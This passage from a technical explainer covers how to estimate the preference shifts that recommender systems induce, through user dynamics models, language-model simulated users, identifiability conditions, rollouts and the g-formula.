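The matrix $A$ describes how preferences persist, $B$ describes the effect of the item, $c$ is a steady pull in some direction, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Mere exposure is the special case where $A$ multiplies every preference by $1-\gamma$, $B$ multiplies the item by $\gamma$, and $c$ is zero. Hedonic adaptation instead sets $B$ to zero and $c$ to $\gamma\bar u$. An analyst who estimates $A$, $B$ and $c$ from logs can see which special case the data resemble. No values of $A$, $B$ and $c$ reproduce biased assimilation, because in that case an item's effect depends on how much the user already likes it.

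Some models in this family leave out $B$. Curmei and colleagues describe Dynamic Poisson Factorization, in which users' preferences drift as random walks regardless of what the system recommends. This may be good enough for forecasting ratings, but it cannot measure influence because it assumes that the induced shift is zero.

| Model | What the analyst assumes | What the data can determine |
|---|---|---|
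| Psychological rules (Curmei and colleagues) | The form of each effect | The strength of each effect and the user's baseline |
| Biased assimilation (Dean and Morgenstern) | Attraction to liked items, repulsion from disliked ones, and the step size | The user's initial preferences |
| Linear state-space model | Linear change and the number of dimensions | $A$, $B$, $c$ and the amount of noise |
| Transformer with a preference layer (Carroll and colleagues) | The choice model and the form of the belief | How any history of slates and choices affects preferences |

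The models lower in the table can represent more kinds of change but need more data. Carroll and colleagues expect that modeling real users, whose preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as about the feed, might require many more logs, and more diverse ones, than modeling their simulated users did. With a few thousand short histories, a linear model may well be the better choice.

### Language models as simulated users

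Language models offer a way around the shortage of data because they already encode a great deal about how people behave before they are given any of a site's logs. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a language model a profile written from a real Amazon customer's purchase history and ask it to pick one of five recommended products. After every five rounds, the model reviews its choices and rewrites the profile, using the original to limit how far it drifts. The simulated user's dynamics therefore depend on the prompt, including how often the profile changes and how closely it must stay to the original. Yang and colleagues use these simulated users to compare how quickly different recommenders narrow what they show. That comparison doesn't establish that the profiles change as real customers' preferences would.

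Tests of single choices give mixed results. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated users 20 items and asked which ones their human counterparts had interacted with. On the MovieLens film dataset, the simulated users were right 79 per cent of the time when the humans had interacted with half of the items, but only 68 per cent when they had interacted with one in ten. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90 per cent in the second case. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three months of logs from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The models overestimated how often people act and made different users look too much alike.

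Preference change is harder to reproduce than choice, as an experiment that measured both shows. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. These people had rated a political statement, seen others' ratings, revised their own if they wished, and chosen whom to follow. The models' choices of whom to follow correlated strongly with the people's, but their changes of belief correlated only weakly. The models also changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 conformed more to others' ratings.

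*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who rated their stance on a topic before and after reading three Reddit comments. When given each person's real initial stance, five of the six models showed no systematic bias, but they changed their stance too often and by too little. People more often kept their stance and occasionally changed it a lot. Without the real initial stance, all six models failed. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), which tested 36 models, likewise found that models match the direction of psychological change better than its size. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, but Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models did not always do better.

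An induced shift is a difference between two paths, so estimating it requires knowing how strongly the user responds to each feed as well as in which direction. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested that response in four small models. Each model was shown five simulated feeds in which one post kept reappearing, then rated that post and some new ones on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised the rating for interest by 0.53 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-4b, and lowered it by 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in GPT-5-nano. If an analyst used these models to estimate the effect of repeated exposure on users, even the direction of the effect would depend on the model.

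A simulated user's activity level can also distort its apparent preferences. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that making simulated users more active led them to accept items that didn't match their tastes in order to keep browsing. If one policy keeps simulated users on the site longer than another, some of the apparent difference in preferences could come from this effect.

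Average results can hide such errors. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Given the same history, a simulator must reproduce the distribution of real people's next decisions, separately for those who end up buying and those who don't. The corresponding test for preference change would compare people who have the same history but then see different slates.

Simulating a natural trajectory also takes many steps, and errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues warn of *simulation drift*, in which each round's output becomes the next round's starting point and the simulated beliefs move away from any that real people hold. The models in their study were reliable only when they started from real stances, so a simulated year under a neutral policy could go wrong within a few rounds, even if it began with an accurate record of what Marta liked in January.

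## What logs can and cannot determine

A user dynamics model can predict the choices in the logs as well as any model could and still give the wrong natural preference trajectory, because a different model may predict those choices equally well. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help. The problem is one of *identifiability*: a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Write $\theta$ for everything about users that the analyst doesn't know, and $P_\theta$ for the probability distribution of the logs such users would generate under the deployed policy. A quantity $q(\theta)$ is identifiable when

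$$P_\theta=P_{\theta'}\;\Rightarrow\;q(\theta)=q(\theta').$$

In words, any two populations that would generate the same logs must also have the same value of $q$. Estimating the induced shift doesn't require every part of $\theta$ to meet this condition, as long as all the models that fit the logs give the same shift. They may give different shifts even if the analyst has chosen a model of the right form, and a wrong form would cause separate errors.

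### Strength of preference and consistency of choice

Because the logit rule multiplies every item's value by $\beta$, choices depend only on the product $\beta u_t$. With $\beta=2$ and preferences of (0.8, 0.2), Marta picks the political interview over the recipe video with probability 0.23. With $\beta=4$ and preferences of (0.4, 0.1), the probability is again 0.23, and the choice probabilities also match on every other slate. We therefore can't tell from the logs whether she has strong preferences and chooses somewhat carelessly or has weaker preferences and chooses more carefully. Halving her preferences throughout the year also halves the induced shift in her preference for politics, from 0.1 to 0.05.

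This does little harm while $\beta$ stays constant. Setting it to 1 only fixes the unit of measurement, so it doesn't affect the sign of a shift or the ratio between two shifts. A change in $\beta$ is harder to interpret. If Marta's choices become more consistent over the year, her preferences may have grown stronger, or the site may have introduced clearer thumbnails that help her find what she already liked.

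In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, $\beta$ depends on the user's current preferences, and a recommender can raise engagement by moving users towards preferences that make them more predictable. An analyst who assumed a constant $\beta$ would mistake some of that predictability for stronger preference. Carroll and colleagues' network avoids this problem in the main test because they supply the correct $\beta$ and represent preferences as directions, which have no length to trade off against $\beta$.

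Choices also do not always reveal the overall level of a user's preferences. The features of each video in Marta's example add up to 1, so adding the same amount to both of her interests raises the value of every video equally and leaves her choices unchanged. Her move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.6) would therefore produce the same choices as a move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.2), in which she loses interest in cooking but her interest in politics stays the same. Adding a "none of these" option with a fixed value would distinguish the two, because Marta would choose it more often in the second case. This method would fail if the appeal of leaving also changed, for example because Marta had less free time.

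Different beliefs about a user's preferences can also imply the same choice probabilities, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may then be unidentifiable. Suppose one analyst holds the 70–30 belief about Marta's January and December preferences, while another is certain that her preferences are (0.68, 0.32). With $\beta=2$, both predict that she will pick the interview over the recipe with probability 0.33. Their predictions differ slightly for other slates. With nine interviews and one recipe, the first analyst predicts that she will pick an interview with probability 0.79, and the second 0.81.

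In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues found that restricting beliefs to a mixture of bell-shaped curves was enough to recover good estimates. They call a known choice model "almost a necessity", because without it or some other assumption, it seems too difficult to infer preferences and learn their dynamics together. They also suggest comparing candidate choice models by how well they predict new choices. This comparison can expose some bad models, but it can't distinguish $\beta=2$ from $\beta=4$ if the analyst can rescale the preferences.

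### Natural change and response to recommendations

Even an analyst who could observe preferences directly might confuse natural change with a response to the feed. In the earlier sport example, mere exposure to a feed that was 65 per cent sport raised a user's taste for sport from 0.50 to 0.60 in ten steps. Hedonic adaptation would produce the same path under any feed if the user had a personal baseline of 0.65 and moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards it at each step. Under a neutral feed of 50 per cent sport, the user's taste would have stayed at 0.50 if exposure were the cause, but would still have reached 0.60 if adaptation were. The shift induced by the original feed is therefore 0.10 under exposure and zero under adaptation.

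Varying the feed distinguishes the explanations. If the site shows 90 per cent sport in one step and 40 per cent in the next, the exposure explanation predicts that taste for sport will rise from 0.500 to 0.540 and then fall to 0.526. The adaptation explanation predicts that it will rise steadily, to 0.515 and then 0.529.

The variation in the feed must not depend on the user's taste, but personalisation makes it do so. Suppose the share of sport in the feed always equals the user's current taste, which is 0.8. Mere exposure then has no effect because the feed already matches their taste, and the logs look like those of a user whom no feed could influence. But ten steps of a feed with 50 per cent sport would lower the impressionable user's taste to 0.60 and leave the other user's at 0.80.

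Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, worked out conditions under which data can separate natural change from response in a linear system. Personalised recommendation is one of their motivating examples of a measurement that may change what it measures. With $u_t$ for the preference state and $x_t$ for the recommended item (they use the letters the other way round), their system is

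$$u_{t+1}=A\,u_t+B\,x_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=x_t^\top C\,u_t+z_t.$$

The first equation is the linear state-space model without its constant pull $c$, so $A$ again determines how preferences change without recommendations, and $B$ determines how they respond to an item. The signal $y_t$ is a number such as a star rating, $C$ links the item's features to the coordinates of the preference state, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. This observation is called *bilinear* because it multiplies the input by the state.

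Nobody observes $u_t$, but substituting the first equation into the second again and again expresses each rating in terms of the items alone:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}x_t^\top C A^i B\,x_{t-i-1}+\text{older effects and noise}.$$

Each matrix $CA^iB$ describes how an item shown $i+1$ steps ago alters the response to today's item. The analyst can estimate these matrices by regressing ratings on the products of today's item with each of the last $L$ items. With a single topic and $A=0.9$, $B=0.1$ and $C=1$, the matrices are the numbers 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Their size reflects how strongly the user responds, and the ratio between successive numbers, 0.9, is $A$. The analyst thus learns how preferences change on their own by observing how quickly the effects of recommendations wear off. To allow for a constant pull, such as the one towards 0.65 in the sport example, the analyst could add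 today's item to the regression as a separate term.

A standard procedure, the Ho-Kalman algorithm, then recovers $A$, $B$ and $C$ up to a change of coordinates. In the one-topic example, doubling $B$ and halving $C$ gives the same ratings, with preferences twice as large. With several topics, the change can also combine cooking and politics in one coordinate. The expected rating $x^\top C u_t$ is the same in all coordinates, so the analyst can still estimate how many stars the deployed policy added to Marta's rating of a political interview. But the distance between two preference states, which Kanwal and Tran use to define an induced shift, depends on the coordinates.

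The estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the trajectory length, so halving it takes about four times as many ratings. This guarantee requires several conditions:

- The system must be stable, meaning that the effects of past items and noise fade.
- The site must draw items at random, independently from step to step, with features that average zero and vary in every direction.
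- Recommendations must be able to move every dimension of preference, and every dimension must eventually affect ratings.

The noise can be heavy-tailed, with occasional extreme values. Sattar and colleagues also derive an error bound that holds for any fixed sequence of items, even if the items weren't selected at random. But a personalised feed isn't fixed in this sense, because it depends on earlier ratings and the noise in them.

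### Why measuring a preference can change it

If the site recommends nothing, $x_t=0$, so the product in the observation equation is zero and the site observes only noise, $y_t=z_t$. Its record would be the same whether Marta's interest in politics were 0.2 or 0.6. The site can learn about a preference only by recommending something, which changes the next preference state by $Bx_t$. An experiment that switched off recommendations for a year would therefore leave no responses to recommendations from which to track the natural trajectory.

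The same applies to individual topics. In Marta's example, her ratings of recipe videos give no direct information about her interest in politics. Her choice from a slate of ten identical videos also gives no information about her preferences, because under the logit rule she picks each video with probability 1/10 whatever she likes.

Balancing the items works better than weakening the recommendations. In the one-topic system, if some items have more political content than average and others have less, their effects on the user cancel on average, while each rating still provides information. Weaker recommendations don't solve the problem, because halving an item's political content halves both its effect on the user and the signal. The analyst then needs four times as many ratings for the same precision, which doubles the total push on the user if earlier effects haven't had time to fade.

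A recommender that ignores how its recommendations affect what it learns can keep a wrong estimate indefinitely. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were correct. If the estimate starts at zero and every measurement requires an input, the standard controller of this kind applies no input, receives no information and keeps its estimate at zero forever. Similarly, a recommender that starts by assuming Marta has no interest in politics could keep withholding political content and never learn whether she likes it. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) attributes the weakness of such controllers to ignoring how each input affects future uncertainty.

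Sattar and colleagues also give a condition that prevents this failure. If part of the measurement doesn't depend on the input, and that part is enough to track the whole state, the estimation error stays bounded whatever the inputs are. For a recommender, a regular survey of users' preferences could provide that part of the measurement.

Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, extend the 2024 guarantee to measurements that include such a part. They still assume that past effects fade, and they say that extending existing methods to systems where some effects never fade is an open question. This matters for recommenders because permanent changes in taste are among the effects analysts most want to detect.

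Learning becomes much harder if an item's effect depends on the user's current preferences, as it does in biased assimilation. In the simplest model of this kind, with three item features and a history length of ten, the regression has 262,146 unknowns for each measured signal, compared with 108 when an item's effect doesn't depend on those preferences. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2025) note in *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* that the stability of such a system depends on the sequence of inputs. Preferences might therefore stabilize under one feed and become extreme under another.

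Even the simpler system needs a lot of data from each person. The 2024 regression has $p^2L$ unknowns for $p$ item features and a memory of $L$ steps. With 20 features and a memory of 30 steps, it has 12,000 unknowns. If Marta rated one video a day, she would need about 33 years to supply that many ratings. An analyst would therefore have to pool data from many users or make stronger assumptions.

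### Lasting differences between people

Pooling data across users can make lasting differences between them look like effects of what they watched. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, analysed this problem for employment, where people who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. Past work may have changed their preferences or opportunities, which he calls *true state dependence*. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, a form of *heterogeneity* that makes past work seem to affect future work even when it doesn't.

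Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns of red and black balls, an idea that carries over to recommenders. Let a red ball stand for picking a political video, and consider two sites:

- On the fixed-taste site, half the users have urns that are 80 per cent red and half have urns that are 20 per cent red. Each user draws a ball and puts it back.
- On the habit-forming site, every user starts with eight red and eight black balls. After each draw, the user puts the ball back and adds nine more of the same colour.

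On both sites, half of all first picks are political. Of the users who pick politics first, 68 per cent pick it again second, compared with 32 per cent of the other users. If a recommender steered everyone to politics on the first visit, the political share of second picks would stay at half on the fixed-taste site but rise to 68 per cent on the habit-forming site.

Longer histories do not always distinguish the two sites. The sites also produce identical patterns over three picks. They differ at the fourth, where users with three political picks in a row choose politics again 79 per cent of the time on the fixed-taste site and 81 per cent on the habit-forming one. If the fixed tastes instead followed a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8/9, the two sites would produce the same patterns at any length. Heckman's own version of the habit-forming urn adds red balls after a red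 draw and nothing after a black one. The chance of drawing red therefore rises with experience, and long individual histories can reveal this rise.

Heckman warns that regressing current behaviour on past behaviour, using data pooled across people, will overstate the effect of the past unless each person has a separate intercept. In his data on married women, estimates that controlled poorly for heterogeneity "dramatically" overstated the effect of past employment. An important effect remained for women past their childbearing years even after he allowed for a very general form of heterogeneity.

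A personal intercept removes only differences that stay fixed. In another of Heckman's urns, some of the balls are replaced at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Earlier draws then help predict later ones for a while without affecting them. Natural preference change can work the same way. If Marta watches more politics for several months because her sister has joined a campaign, her viewing in March predicts her viewing in April without causing it. Heckman found that the unmeasured differences among the women changed over time, and that modelling them wrongly distorted the estimated effect of past employment.

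### When choice histories reveal a hidden state

Under stronger conditions, histories can identify the dynamics of a hidden state that changes over time and responds to past events. Hu and Shum (2008; journal version 2012) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* that five periods of data from many people are enough, or four if the same rules apply in every period. Their result is *nonparametric*, meaning that it assumes no particular formula for the choice model or the dynamics, so in principle the choice model doesn't have to be known in advance.

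The proof uses past and future observations as separate measurements of the hidden state between them. When there are only a few possible states and observations, the analyst can fix yesterday's and today's observations and arrange the probabilities of the remaining ones in a matrix $M$, with a row for each possible observation tomorrow and a column for each possible observation two days ago. This matrix factorises as

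$$M=F\,D\,P.$$

Here $F$ contains the probabilities of tomorrow's observations for each hidden state, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities of today's observation, and $P$ contains the probabilities of the hidden states given the past. Because $F$ doesn't depend on yesterday's observation and $P$ doesn't depend on today's, the analyst can compare $M$ for two values of each observation to cancel $P$ and obtain a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of $F$. The rest of the dynamics can then be derived.

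Several of the conditions are demanding for a recommender:

- What happens next may depend on the current period but not on earlier ones. A recommender that uses a person's whole history violates this unless the data include a summary of everything it uses, such as its stored profile of the user.
- Yesterday's preferences may affect today's slate and choice only through yesterday's observed data or today's preferences.
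- Different preference states must lead to sufficiently different later observations. They must also differ in how today's observation depends on yesterday's.
- The analyst must choose a scale for the hidden state, for example by labelling each state with the median of the next observation. The scale of preferences is therefore still a convention.

Hu and Shum note that a continuous hidden state with only discrete observations fails the third condition, and that its dynamics may then be unidentifiable without further assumptions. Marta's picks alone fail this condition because they are discrete and her preferences are continuous. Viewing time is continuous and could help, but the main proof also treats the hidden state as a single number, and her preferences are a vector. An assumed choice model is one way to supply the missing information, so Carroll and colleagues' reliance on one is easier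 to defend.

Proving identifiability also doesn't establish how much data a precise estimate needs. In slides presenting the result, Hu and Shum simulated 50,000 people with one yes-or-no observation per period and a hidden state that could take only two values. The standard error for one of the transition probabilities was 0.135 when they used only the observations and 0.0075 when they also used the hidden state.

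### Which data resolve which ambiguity

Different kinds of data resolve different ambiguities, and none resolves all of them.

| Ambiguity | Data that help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences or consistent choices | Choices combined with repeated preference reports | Whether users keep using the reporting scale in the same way |
| Overall level of preference | A "none of these" option, or preference reports | Whether the appeal of leaving the site has changed |
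| Different beliefs that imply the same choices | Varied slates and repeated choices | Small differences, unless there are many observations |
| Natural change or response to the feed | Slates varied independently of taste, with repeated measurement | The coordinates of the preference state |
| Lasting differences or effects of exposure | Slates varied independently of taste, with later measurement of the same users | How each individual would have responded |

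Carroll and colleagues are hopeful about logs collected under many diverse policies, which they expect to be common in practice. That diversity is much less useful if the site chose each user's policy based on the user's tastes. If it tried one policy on sports fans and another on newcomers, the effects of the policies would be mixed up with differences between the groups. The logs also need to include the kinds of slates that the neutral policy would show.

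Varying the slates can itself affect users. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a model in which users' preferences move toward what is recommended. In this model, users' long-term preferences were significantly affected by how much the algorithm explored rather than exploiting what it had already learned. A site that randomises some slates to learn about its users therefore also changes the deployed policy whose influence it wants to measure.

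Measuring the same person repeatedly helps separate lasting tastes from passing ones, but repeated choices alone only improve the estimate of $\beta u_t$. To estimate $\beta$ separately, the site could ask Marta each month how much she wants to see politics, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare her answers with her choices. Her answers wouldn't depend on that day's slate the way her choices do. But a 7 in December may not mean what a 7 meant in January, and asking the question may change her interest or behaviour.

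Asking users about their preferences can't replace showing them varied slates, either. If the feed stayed at 65 per cent sport, we couldn't distinguish exposure from adaptation even with a perfectly accurate survey.

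## Running the model under the neutral policy

Once an analyst has a user dynamics model and a neutral policy, they can simulate the slates Marta would see and the choices she would make. Each simulated sequence is a *rollout*, and averaging many rollouts estimates her natural preference trajectory. The rollouts can start after her last logged visit, to forecast her future preferences, or at her first visit, to estimate how her preferences would have changed from the start. Carroll and colleagues call the procedures for these two cases Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

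### Forecasting from today

Algorithm 1 takes a user's real slates and choices up to step $T$, a policy, and a later step $H$ at which to stop. It uses the trained transformer, which turns a history into a belief about the user's next preferences. Each rollout repeats four operations:

1. Run the network on the history so far to get a belief about the user's preferences at the next step.
2. Draw the next slate from the neutral policy.
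3. Use the belief and the choice model to calculate the probability of each choice from that slate, and draw one choice.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history as if they had really happened.

After reaching step $H$, the algorithm returns to the real history and starts another rollout. It then averages the beliefs from all the rollouts at each future step.

Suppose the network starts with the earlier 70–30 belief about Marta, which gives a 30 per cent probability to her more political December preferences. The random slate holds one recipe video and one political interview, and we ignore any effect of the slate on her tastes. She picks the interview in about 33 per cent of rollouts, and in those the probability of the December preferences rises to about 50 per cent. In the others it falls to about 20 per cent. The average across rollouts is still 30 per cent, because a simulated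 click gives no new information about the real Marta. The average should move only if the network has learned that preferences change over time or in response to slates.

With a thousand rollouts, the standard error of that 33 per cent is about 1.5 percentage points. More rollouts would reduce it but wouldn't correct any mistakes in the network.

Algorithm 1 can also start with no history, in which case it simulates a typical newcomer's first choice, so each rollout in effect creates a new user. Carroll and colleagues ran 1,000 of these rollouts under random recommendations to estimate how their simulated population's preferences would change naturally. These rollouts are enough for an analyst who needs only the average natural trajectory, provided the newcomers in the training logs resemble the users in question.

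The analyst forecasts the induced shift for an existing user by running Algorithm 1 twice from the same history, once under the deployed policy and once under the neutral one, and taking the difference between the two results. For Marta, this gives the induced shift over the next year, measured from preferences the site may already have influenced.

### Reconstructing the path from the first visit

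To estimate last year's shift for Marta herself, Algorithm 2 first infers her initial preferences. A second network uses her later slates and choices to assign a probability to each possible initial preference state. Carroll and colleagues train this network by scoring how well its probabilities predict users' first choices. Because these probabilities don't take Marta's own first choice into account, the algorithm multiplies each one by the probability of that choice given that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

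A third network works like the one in Algorithm 1 but also takes the belief about initial preferences as an input. It learns by reconstructing real users' choices from that belief and their interactions so far. The algorithm then sets Marta's real history aside and runs Algorithm 1 from an empty history, using this third network. In symbols, with $h_T$ for her real history and $u_T^{\pi_0}$ for her preferences at step $T$ had the neutral policy applied from the start,

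$$\mathbb{P}(u_T^{\pi_0}\mid h_T)\;\approx\;\sum_{u_0}\mathbb{P}(u_T^{\pi_0}\mid u_0)\,\mathbb{P}(u_0\mid h_T).$$

The last factor is the backward inference, and the one before it comes from the rollouts.

On a personalised site, Marta's first click helps determine her next slate, so the second network can partly infer the click from the slates that followed. The multiplication step may then count the same click twice, because it assumes that, given her initial preferences, her first choice is independent of her later record.

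A larger loss of accuracy comes from recovering only Marta's initial preferences, not her whole internal state. Newcomers with the same preferences may differ in what they expect from the feed or in how easily it influences them, and Algorithm 2 can't fully distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces accuracy but think it is the best they can do without further assumptions. Their simulation probably understates the problem, because all of its users start with the same expectations about the feed and are equally easy to influence. Even so, their from-the-start estimates were somewhat worse than their other estimates.

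Even if we knew a user's whole initial state, we wouldn't know about events later in the year. If Marta's sister took the campaign job in June, we couldn't learn that from Marta's state in January, and the rollouts wouldn't include it. They would include the average effect of the election if the training logs came from the same year. Algorithm 2 therefore estimates what would have happened to users who started out like Marta, which may differ from what would have happened to her. If most of her new interest in politics came from her sister's job, the analyst could wrongly attribute it to the site.

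### How one-step errors compound

In training, the network predicts each choice from a real history, but in a rollout the history includes choices it simulated earlier. Suppose the network wrongly gives Marta a 43 per cent chance of picking the interview instead of 33 per cent, and still updates its estimate of her preferences as before. After one simulated choice, the average probability of the December preferences rises from 30 to about 33 per cent, although nothing has happened to her. The network then predicts the next choice from this inflated estimate, which makes another political click more likely.

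How quickly such errors grow depends on the dynamics. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof for models that predict the next state from the current one. If each prediction is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, and the model multiplies any gap between two states by at most $L$ per step, then the error after $K$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0.01$. Under mere exposure with $\gamma=0.1$, each step preserves nine-tenths of any gap, so $L=0.9$ and the error can never exceed 0.1. With $L=1$, the error can reach 0.1 after ten steps and 0.3 after thirty. With $L=1.1$, the limit is about 0.16 after ten steps and 1.6 after thirty, which is useless for an interest measured from 0 to 1. Biased assimilation can behave like the $L=1.1$ case, because with a step size of 0.1, a weak liking or dislike grows by about a tenth each time the user sees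 the item.

The proof also requires the one-step error to stay below $\epsilon$ for every history the rollout generates. Random slates can produce histories unlike any in the logs, so a low error on held-out logs doesn't guarantee this.

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators of shoppers on a large Asian e-commerce platform. In *replay*, a simulator predicts each action from the real history, while in a *rollout* its own actions determine what comes next. Two simulators, Customer-R1 and OPTD, predicted 31 and 32 per cent of actions correctly in replay. The researchers then used rollouts to simulate a randomised test the platform had run on two ranking policies. Customer-R1 reproduced only 19 per cent of the real difference in click-through rate, and OPTD reproduced 71 per cent. The test measured clicks, not preferences, but an induced preference shift is also a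 difference between two policies. An analyst who chose a simulator by its next-action accuracy could therefore get an estimate of the shift that is several times too small.

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) explains that learning a separate, direct prediction for each future step partly avoids compounding errors. Carroll and colleagues used a similar shortcut instead of running Algorithm 2 in full. In their simulation, a slate is a mixture of content types, and the neutral (random) policy always shows the same even mixture. Because this slate doesn't depend on what the user chooses, they could give it to the network at every step and train the network to output later preferences without simulating any choices.

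### When a model of one policy's users applies to another

A network that predicts perfectly under the deployed policy can still be wrong under the neutral one. Its predictions are reliable under the neutral policy only if two conditions hold.

The first is that the logs contain everything the old policy used that also predicts behaviour. Formally, among users with the same logged history $h_t$, the next slate must be unrelated to the hidden state:

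$$s_{t+1}\perp z_{t+1}\mid h_t.$$

Suppose the recommender also had access to Marta's web searches and started showing her debates after she looked up a candidate. If the analyst's logs omit the searches, the model will attribute her growing interest in politics to the political slates that preceded it. *gfoRmula* (2019), which describes software for this kind of analysis, notes that researchers often call the condition that rules out this error "no unmeasured confounding".

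The condition doesn't require the logs to record everything that affects preferences. The sister's new job doesn't violate it if the job could affect the recommendations only through clicks that are in the logs. The condition holds by construction in Carroll and colleagues' setup, where the policy depends only on past slates and choices. On a real site, an analyst would also need any location data, contact lists or stored profiles that the recommender used. Shortening the histories to save computing time can violate the condition if the recommender used the part that the analyst removed.

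The second condition is *overlap*. In any situation that can arise under the neutral policy, the logged policy must have some chance of showing every slate the neutral policy might show. If the logged policy never showed a user an item, the logs contain no information on whether that item suits them (Tian and Ekstrand, 2020, *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*). A model can still estimate the user's response by generalising from similar users or items, but the estimate then depends on the model's assumptions.

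On real sites, overlap can't hold for every individual slate, because even a catalogue of 1,000 videos allows more than $10^{23}$ different slates of ten. So analysts have to describe slates by a few features, such as the share of each topic, and assume that the other differences don't matter.

Carroll and colleagues' logs overlapped unusually well with the neutral policy. Half came from a policy that chose the neutral slate 80 per cent of the time. If it chose independently at each of the ten steps, about 11 per cent of its histories, and so about 5 per cent of all the logs, contained only neutral slates. A commercial recommender's logs might contain no such histories.

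### The general formula behind rollouts

Epidemiologists faced the same problem long before recommender researchers did. James Robins, a physician, published the *g-formula* in 1986 to estimate the effects of treatments that change over time. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, his interest came partly from his experience of adjusting patients' treatment as their condition changed. For a recommender, the probability of a sequence of slates and choices under the neutral policy is

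$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi_0}(s_{0:H},x_{0:H})=\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi_0(s_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\mathbb{P}(x_t\mid s_t,h_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy chooses a given slate, and the second is the probability of the user's response. The same expression with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_0$ describes the logs. The two conditions justify the g-formula's replacing the policy's factor while keeping the user's. Algorithm 1 draws random sequences from this product. The formula gives only the probabilities of slates and choices, so the analyst still needs the choice model to estimate preferences.

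A worked example in Hernán and Robins's textbook, *Causal Inference* (2024), shows why simpler comparisons fail. In the example, doctors may treat 32,000 hypothetical people with HIV at each of two visits. At the second visit, patients with a low count of CD4 immune cells have an 80 per cent chance of treatment, and the others have a 40 per cent chance. Treatment has no effect on the final health score, although early treatment improves the cell count. Yet patients treated twice average 54.7 on the score, and those never treated average 68.0. Even among patients with the same cell count, the treated group averages 8 points lower.

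The g-formula instead lets the cell counts take the values they would have under each plan. If nobody received treatment, 25 per cent would have a high count and average 84, and 75 per cent a low count and average 52:

$$0.25\times 84+0.75\times 52=60.$$

If everybody received treatment, half would have a high count and average 76, and the other half would have a low count and average 44, so the overall average would also be 60. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct.

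Clicks in a recommender have the same role as the cell count, since earlier slates affect them and they affect later slates. An analyst who ignores Marta's clicks misses the reasons for her later slates. But comparing her only with users who made the same clicks can also mislead, because users who clicked on politics after seeing very different slates probably differed beforehand. A rollout avoids both problems by generating new clicks in response to the neutral slates.

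Simple equations for the user's responses risk the *g-null paradox*. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, describe it as guaranteed misspecification when past treatment affects the intermediate measurements, even if the conditions for causal inference hold. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that it can produce an apparent effect where none exists. McGrath and colleagues therefore advise against overly simple models, which is a reason to prefer a flexible network when the logs contain enough data to fit one. *G-Net* (2020), for example, uses a neural network to predict patients' outcomes under alternative treatment strategies.

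### Reweighting the logs instead

An analyst can also estimate outcomes under the neutral policy without modelling users at all. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to logged trajectories that the random policy would have produced more often. The weight of a trajectory is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The user's factors are the same in both and cancel, leaving

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_0(s_t\mid h_{t-1})}{\pi(s_t\mid h_{t-1})}.$$

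The weighted average of an outcome then estimates its average under the neutral policy. The outcome has to be something the site observed, such as a survey answer or a choice from a fixed test slate. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* explains that the g-formula and this kind of weighting express the same quantity. With limited data, g-formula rollouts inherit the user model's errors, while the weights can be so uneven that a few trajectories determine the result.

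Suppose a site chooses among six possible slates. Its logged policy shows its current favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent of the time, while the random policy gives each slate a probability of 1/6. Each showing of the favourite multiplies the weight by about 0.185, and each showing of another slate multiplies it by 8.33. The mean squared weight per step is

$$0.9\times 0.185^2+0.1\times 8.33^2\approx 7.0.$$

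As a rule of thumb, the mean squared weight is the number of logged trajectories that carry as much information as one trajectory from the random policy. For ten steps, it is the one-step value (6.975 before rounding) raised to the tenth power, or about 270 million.

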